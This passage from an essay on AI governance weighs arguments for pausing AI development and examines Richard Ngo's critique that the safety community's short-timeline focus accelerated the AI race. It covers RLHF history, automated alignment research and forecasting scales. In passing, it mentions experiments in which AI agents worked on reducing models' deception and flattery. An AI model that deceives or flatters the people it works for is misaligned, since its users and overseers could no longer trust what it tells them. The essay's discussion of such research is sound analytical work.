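Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will have great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He would stop if he came to believe otherwise. For now, he wants a law that can slow companies down when their models become more capable but not correspondingly safer.

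The argument about China is strong against a long American pause that China doesn't join, because a 6–12-month lead would run out well before a ten-year delay ended. It is much weaker against a two-month pause to improve security, because without better security China could get the same technology sooner by stealing it. Amodei also supports export controls on chips, which could extend the lead and give the United States more time to work on safety.

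His claim that companies can make the risks very small is more disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If Mowshowitz is right, a modest slowdown may not leave enough time to meet the standards superintelligence requires.

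Delay also has drawbacks. An intelligence explosion might bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and some people will die if those cures arrive later. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider these drawbacks, and warn that governments could abuse the power to slow AI down. For example, a badly designed rule might let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

A pause could also make later progress more sudden. If companies stop large training runs but keep buying chips and finding better algorithms, they could make several years' progress within months of starting again. A pause on large training runs alone would have the same flaw as Anthropic's delay, on a larger scale. This is a good reason to limit research as well as training.

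Others doubt the motives of the companies that ask for a slowdown. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the main criticisms: that the companies wanted rules that would protect them from competitors, that they were naive about China, and that they could in theory stop the work themselves. The last criticism overlooks the risk that a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one. It applies better to small steps, such as moving staff to safety work, which a company can take alone without losing its place.

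The signatories also disagreed about how fast AI should go, even though they agreed that it needs "pacing". Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who signed the statement and had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate". That would cap a future explosion without slowing present progress. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, wants a delay of many years.

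### Policies that help at any date

Nobody knows when an intelligence explosion might happen, so policies that would be useful in any case are an appealing place to start. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour many actions that improve decision-making, because better decisions would help with several grand challenges at once. Reporting requirements and better security at AI companies would also be useful either way. Even without an explosion, governments will need to understand AI, and better security would help stop criminals from stealing models that are good at hacking.

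A pause is different because most of its benefit depends on an early explosion. Suppose a one-year pause does a fixed amount of harm by delaying benefits, and does good only if an explosion was about to begin. It is worthwhile if the chance of an explosion, multiplied by the good the pause would do in that case, exceeds the harm. Someone who puts the chance at 20%, like Erdil, would need the good to be more than five times the harm, while someone who puts it at 50% would need it to be more than twice the harm. For a danger as large as human extinction, either condition may be easy to meet, but only if people can use the year to reduce the risk substantially.

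Reporting and security should therefore come first, partly because they make a later pause more effective. Governments can't enforce a 15% cap on research computing power if they don't know how companies use their chips. Better reporting would also show whether an explosion was becoming more likely, which would help governments judge whether a pause was worth its downsides.

Governments can't wait for proof before they prepare to slow AI down. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence appears. A legislature could decide now who can order a pause, what evidence would justify one, and how inspectors would check that companies had complied. Passing such a law and hiring the inspectors could easily take more than a year. On Christiano's forecast, there is a one-in-three chance that this would be too late and that only the companies could act in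 time.

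## Richard Ngo's criticism of planning around one event

Richard Ngo, who used to forecast AI's capabilities and risks on OpenAI's governance team, argued in a June 2026 post on X that the safety community's focus on an early intelligence explosion has narrowed its thinking and fed the race it fears. He describes this focus in order to criticise it, so the post is not an endorsement of short timelines.

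Ngo has spent most of his career among the people he criticises. He told Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast *Manifold*, that he read the forum LessWrong in high school. He later worked as a research engineer at DeepMind, spent a year on a PhD in the philosophy of machine learning, and joined OpenAI because Sam Altman wanted an in-house futurist.

His June post makes five connected claims:

1. Taking AGI seriously became a mark of being a good person.
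2. To people who take it seriously, the future then seems to depend on who controls recursive self-improvement.
3. This drives them to seek that control, which feeds the race.
4. A deadline of 2027 or 2028 shuts down other ideas.
5. Most people who believe in the deadline can't say concretely what will happen by then.

Ngo made exceptions for Kokotajlo and Christiano, and he accepts that AI will become very powerful. In an August essay, *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), he called the alignment problem "real and extremely important". He does not expect a "software-only singularity", another name for a software-driven intelligence explosion, but most of his criticism would apply even if one were coming.

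### A mark of being a good person

Nobody has measured whether people in the safety community earn moral credit for taking AGI seriously. The evidence is mostly testimony, including Ngo's own. He found that he had once voted strongly against a forum post about criticising AGI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He also admits that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined the company.

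This shows that fear and ambition can distort a safety researcher's judgement, which is slightly different from the first claim. In a more relevant forum comment, Ngo observes that effective altruists constantly ask whether a potential ally is "value-aligned", meaning they share the movement's principles. He thinks Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX who was convicted of fraud, may well have passed that test. But Bankman-Fried lacked the ordinary ethics that the movement took for granted.

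Social pressure can also discourage people from believing in an explosion, as one of Field and colleagues' interviewees said it does in universities. The belief can therefore help or harm someone's reputation, depending on where they work.

### How safety researchers helped start the race

Ngo's evidence for the third claim is mostly historical. In *What just happened?*, he argues that people who joined OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to make AI safe did much of the work that made language models useful.

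At OpenAI, Christiano, Irving, Leike and Amodei worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Amodei also pushed to build larger models, arguing in part that safety research needed them. Some alignment researchers joined another OpenAI project, WebGPT, which let a model search the internet, because they thought this would make the model more honest. WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch drew many billions of dollars into AI.

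DeepMind's leaders had thought an AI needed a body, or at least a simulated one, to become intelligent. They paid little attention to OpenAI's early language models until Irving joined DeepMind from OpenAI and argued that language was enough. In 2020 he helped start work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Anthropic's first paper described building a general language assistant as a way to study alignment.

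Researchers disagree about how much this mattered. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations instead. Ngo replies that OpenAI's human raters preferred a model trained with RLHF to one 135 times larger that had learned by imitation. But Beth Barnes, who founded METR, points out that the smaller model had probably learned the tastes of the raters judging it, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of RLHF.

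### Whether the race would have happened anyway

Microsoft, Google and Meta had plenty of money and commercial reasons to build better AI, and Google's researchers had invented the transformer. Computing power was also getting cheaper for everyone, so Ngo himself rejects the journalist Karen Hao's claim that only OpenAI could have produced large language models. Once any company had a popular chatbot, the others would probably have followed.

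It is much less clear *when* this would have happened. DeepMind had talent and money but was pursuing a different theory of intelligence, so the delay without safety researchers might have been years. Nobody can test this, as a commenter on *What just happened*, the previous essay in Ngo's series, implied by asking how the ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress would have looked if nobody had publicly attempted alignment research.

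Another commenter on that essay suggested a simpler explanation for the community's record: advancing capabilities was much easier than advancing alignment, and drawing attention to AGI will always make some people race towards it. If so, the community may not have had a much better option, and its poor results don't prove that it made bad decisions. A third commenter expected many readers to think the world is better off with Anthropic in it, arguing that Anthropic has done more alignment work than whichever company would have taken its place and will probably support efforts to pause.

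People at the companies often told themselves that someone else would build the technology if they didn't. Ngo replies that the most likely alternative was usually another group of researchers who said they were motivated by safety. Suppose each of three companies would have held back if the other two had. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would change little, even though all three stopping together would have changed a great deal.

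The history therefore supports a limited version of the third claim. Safety researchers probably made the race start earlier, and they helped determine which companies led it, but commercial incentives were strong enough that some kind of race was likely. Ngo's conclusion doesn't depend on a stronger version. In *What just happened?* he says he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He is more confident that nobody should trust people with great power if their efforts regularly achieve the opposite of what they intend.

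### A self-fulfilling forecast

The claim that short timelines help to fulfil themselves goes further than this history. A commenter on *What just happened* quotes Ngo describing a pattern he calls "jumping down the slippery slope", in which people see an outcome as so inevitable that their own contribution hardly matters, and end up bringing it closer. Someone who believes an explosion is coming in 2027 whatever they do may decide it is best to work for the company they trust most, which then moves faster.

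Researchers also had a more technical reason to hurry, the overhang argument. According to this argument, if companies hold back while chips and money pile up, they will later make years of progress suddenly, while building AI sooner uses up the easy improvements and makes later progress more gradual. Christiano wrote that a world where training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion was significantly better than one where they cost $1 billion, because it left less room for a sudden increase.

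The argument for speeding up one input to AI progress works only if another, such as the supply of chips, still limits progress later. Ngo objects that safety researchers found reasons to speed up almost every input, including algorithms, investment and hardware, each time assuming that some other input would remain scarce. He also notes that if timelines are short because better software alone can now cause an intelligence explosion, much of the work that people justified as reducing a future surplus of chips has brought that explosion closer.

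However, the wish to control recursive self-improvement is older than the 2027 deadline. Wei Dai, a long-time member of the community, replied to Ngo that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had planned for years to build a self-improving, friendly AI with a small team. Ngo thought this probably overstated how far the institute meant to build the AI itself. He added that the plan would have failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve the underlying theory. Either way, people can want to control an explosion because they think it will be decisive, even if they don't think it is close.

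A short deadline could still make the wish more urgent. Ngo says Anthropic has become the unofficial cultural, financial and leadership centre of effective altruism, and he worries that the rest of the movement will mostly serve as its recruiting pipeline. If he is right, people who fear an intelligence explosion are gathering at one of the companies most likely to start one.

Belief in an early explosion also makes people try to prevent one. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". A month earlier, Ngo had complained that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to push the frontier. Smith (2026) reports in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with Coxon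 about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger nevertheless stayed at Anthropic and defended it as trying its best.

Efforts to slow AI down have been weak so far. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's delay to pretraining, for example, would barely postpone dangerous capabilities. The forecast therefore seems more likely to have sped up AI than to have slowed it, but this could change if belief in the forecast leads governments to impose a real slowdown.

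### Automated alignment as a test case

Many safety researchers now hope to have AI do most of the alignment research. Ngo thinks this repeats the old mistake. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he worries that building an automated alignment researcher is so similar to building an automated capabilities researcher that an organisation pursuing the first will make a lot of progress towards the second. In *What just happened?*, he imagines that if people had tried to automate alignment research a few years earlier, they might have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

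The experiments described earlier support part of this concern. AI agents did well at safety problems that they could score automatically, and capabilities research has many more problems of that kind. But the agents' methods for reducing deception or flattery don't necessarily make a model better at research. How much safety and capabilities research overlap depends on the project.

One reader asked Ngo whether interpretability, which he has supported, would also increase capabilities. The same question applies to his preferred theoretical work. He has told commenters that he has intuitions about why conceptual progress helps alignment more than capabilities, but still needs to explain them. Until he does, his critics can say he is making the kind of judgement about relative benefits that he distrusts in others.

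### The ideas that a deadline shuts out

A project that needs five years is hard to justify to someone who expects everything to be decided within a year. Theory and long training programmes have become lower priorities in technical research for this reason. Forethought gives examples from outside research. Outreach to high-school and college students is much less valuable if AI research is automated by 2027 than by 2035. The same is true of supporting candidates for state office, who need time to rise to more powerful positions.

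Dropping such a project can be the right decision if the deadline is likely to be real. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* also argues that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer. But this reply applies only to existing projects, not to ideas that nobody develops because they sound too slow to be worth discussing.

Ngo gives agent foundations as an example. He thinks a deeper theory of intelligence could help people align neural networks that companies built without such a theory. He argues that Christiano overlooked this possibility in his influential plan for aligning AI built with existing methods, because he treated "understanding intelligence" as an alternative way to build AGI. That plan dates from around the time OpenAI was founded, so a 2027 deadline can't explain the omission.

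Some people also rejected the theory on its merits. One reader doubted that intelligence is simple enough for a theory like those in physics. Ngo answered that motion and the diversity of life had also looked hopelessly complicated before Newton and Darwin. Another reader, who had contributed results to agent foundations, loved the field as mathematics but saw little connection to aligning the AI that companies are building now.

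Money and prestige can narrow research even when nobody mentions a date. In a reply to *What just happened?*, a member of the research group ACS recalled that the group had noticed in early 2023 how much language models would gain from having somewhere to write down their thoughts. They saw this as an easy way to advance capabilities, so they published nothing and worked on theory instead. The group then struggled to keep staff and attract funding, and got no credit for the research it had avoided. The member added that Kokotajlo is famous for his integrity partly because he joined OpenAI before leaving it, and that he would have had trouble getting noticed if he had refused to join.

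Politics can also narrow the field, as in one case that had nothing to do with timelines. Ngo says that Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's organisation, offered him a job in agent foundations and then withdrew it because it feared his controversial political opinions would make other researchers harder to hire. Ngo took this as a sign that the organisation would be a worse place for open-ended thinking, though some readers thought its concern was reasonable.

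The fourth claim is therefore plausible, but the cause it proposes is hard to separate from these others. A better test would compare projects that funders rejected as too slow with those they rejected as unpromising, but nobody has published such a comparison.

### What is supposed to happen by 2028

The charge of vagueness doesn't apply to the best-known forecasts, such as Kokotajlo's scenario or the one Christiano described to Patel. Ngo exempted Kokotajlo and Christiano, so quoting them doesn't answer his criticism of most other people.

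The interviews by Field and colleagues are more relevant. Most participants described a similar path to automated research, a more specific account than Ngo's criticism would suggest. But that account doesn't cover how AI would affect governments, companies or ordinary people by 2028, and people who agree to an interview on the subject have probably thought about it more than most.

METR's November report gave believers in short timelines a measurement of AI speeding up research at a leading company, which they had lacked in June. The measurement is evidence for an early explosion, but most people's expectations are no more concrete than before. Someone who accepts that Anthropic's pace has doubled might expect superintelligence in 2027, or years of progress at two or three times the old rate. To answer Ngo, believers in short timelines would each have to say what they expect to see by a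 certain date and what they will conclude if they don't see it.

A commenter on *Enough about AI timelines* argued that specific forecasts can help people out of a vague sense that disaster is inevitable and nothing can be done. The commenter added that forecasting models sometimes give later dates than the mood at AI companies and Bay Area house parties suggests. If so, some people get their deadlines from that mood rather than from the models, which fits Ngo's description.

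In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023), Ngo had proposed tracking progress by treating AGI as a continuous scale instead of a single threshold. A system is a "*t*-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects in pictures and judge whether sentences are grammatical. Higher levels would require AI to beat experts who have a day, a month or longer.

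Suppose an AI reaches the one-hour level today and *t* doubles every four months. Then *t* would reach eight hours, a workday, in one year and 160 hours, a working month, in about two and a half years. Someone could make a different plan for each level instead of basing every decision on a single year.

METR's time horizons also use human working time, but mostly for software tasks. Ngo's scale is more demanding because it covers most cognitive tasks and compares AI with most experts. That breadth also makes it less useful for predicting an intelligence explosion. An AI that was very good at AI research but poor at most other work would score low, even though it might be able to start the feedback loop.

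### Why people believe it and whether it is true

The belief in short timelines could still be true even if it spread for bad reasons. Suppose careful forecasters predict an early explosion 80% of the time when one is coming and 20% of the time when it isn't. Hearing one of them predict it should multiply the odds by four, which would raise a 20% probability to 50%. Suppose someone who wants to fit in would make the same prediction 90% of the time in either case. That person's prediction should leave the probability at 20%.

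Ngo's first claim is therefore a reason to give less weight to agreement within the community, but not a reason to think an explosion is further away. People still have to judge the benchmark data, the limits on computing power and the strength of the feedback loop directly. The same applies to agreement among sceptics, who may also share a view because their colleagues do.

Ngo recalls Jan Leike arguing at DeepMind in 2019 that AGI was about six years away, when almost nobody else there agreed. Amodei held a similar view. Although both were wrong to expect AGI by now, they were right that progress would be much faster than most people thought.

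Spreading a true belief can also do harm. If talk of an imminent intelligence explosion attracts investors and rivals, honest warnings may shorten the time left to prepare. A commenter on *What just happened* asked whether safety researchers should therefore stop discussing superintelligence in public, or even dismiss it as hype, but thought they should not. Another commenter replied that people should follow the ethics of a five-year-old by saying true things, not hiding their views, and not founding companies that advance capabilities.

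The safety movement's past harm does not prove that slowing AI development is pointless. A commenter on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* agreed that the movement had sparked an arms race, the opposite of its goal, but still favoured slower development because it would leave more time to respond to warning signs that do damage without wiping out humanity.

### What Ngo would have people do

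Ngo wants the community to panic less about short timelines and to stop justifying research by its supposed effect on the race. He compares such arguments to a fund manager who says the market is a bubble but promises to sell before it bursts. The manager might be right, but investors should be suspicious, and their money makes the bubble bigger.

Instead, Ngo favours research that aims for deep scientific understanding, done by people willing to give up money or power when their principles require it. He thinks they should state publicly what would change their minds and admit it when events prove them wrong. He is more enthusiastic about the movement to pause AI than about the rest of the alignment community, though he worries that it doesn't distinguish well enough between policies that could concentrate power and those that wouldn't.

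People can also bend principles to suit themselves. One commenter observed that members of a group may agree that integrity matters but disagree about whether it forbids advancing capabilities at all. Another replied that once a community has settled on its rules, members find it hard to change them when they become inconvenient. By contrast, someone who judges each action by its expected consequences can always find new evidence for joining an AI company.

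Ngo also suggests that each person should decide as though choosing for many others. He thinks this would lead people to refuse jobs at unethical organisations and to choose research that rewards deep investigation. But someone choosing for a whole community could still divide the work, with some people preparing for an intelligence explosion in 2027 and others developing ideas that may take ten years.
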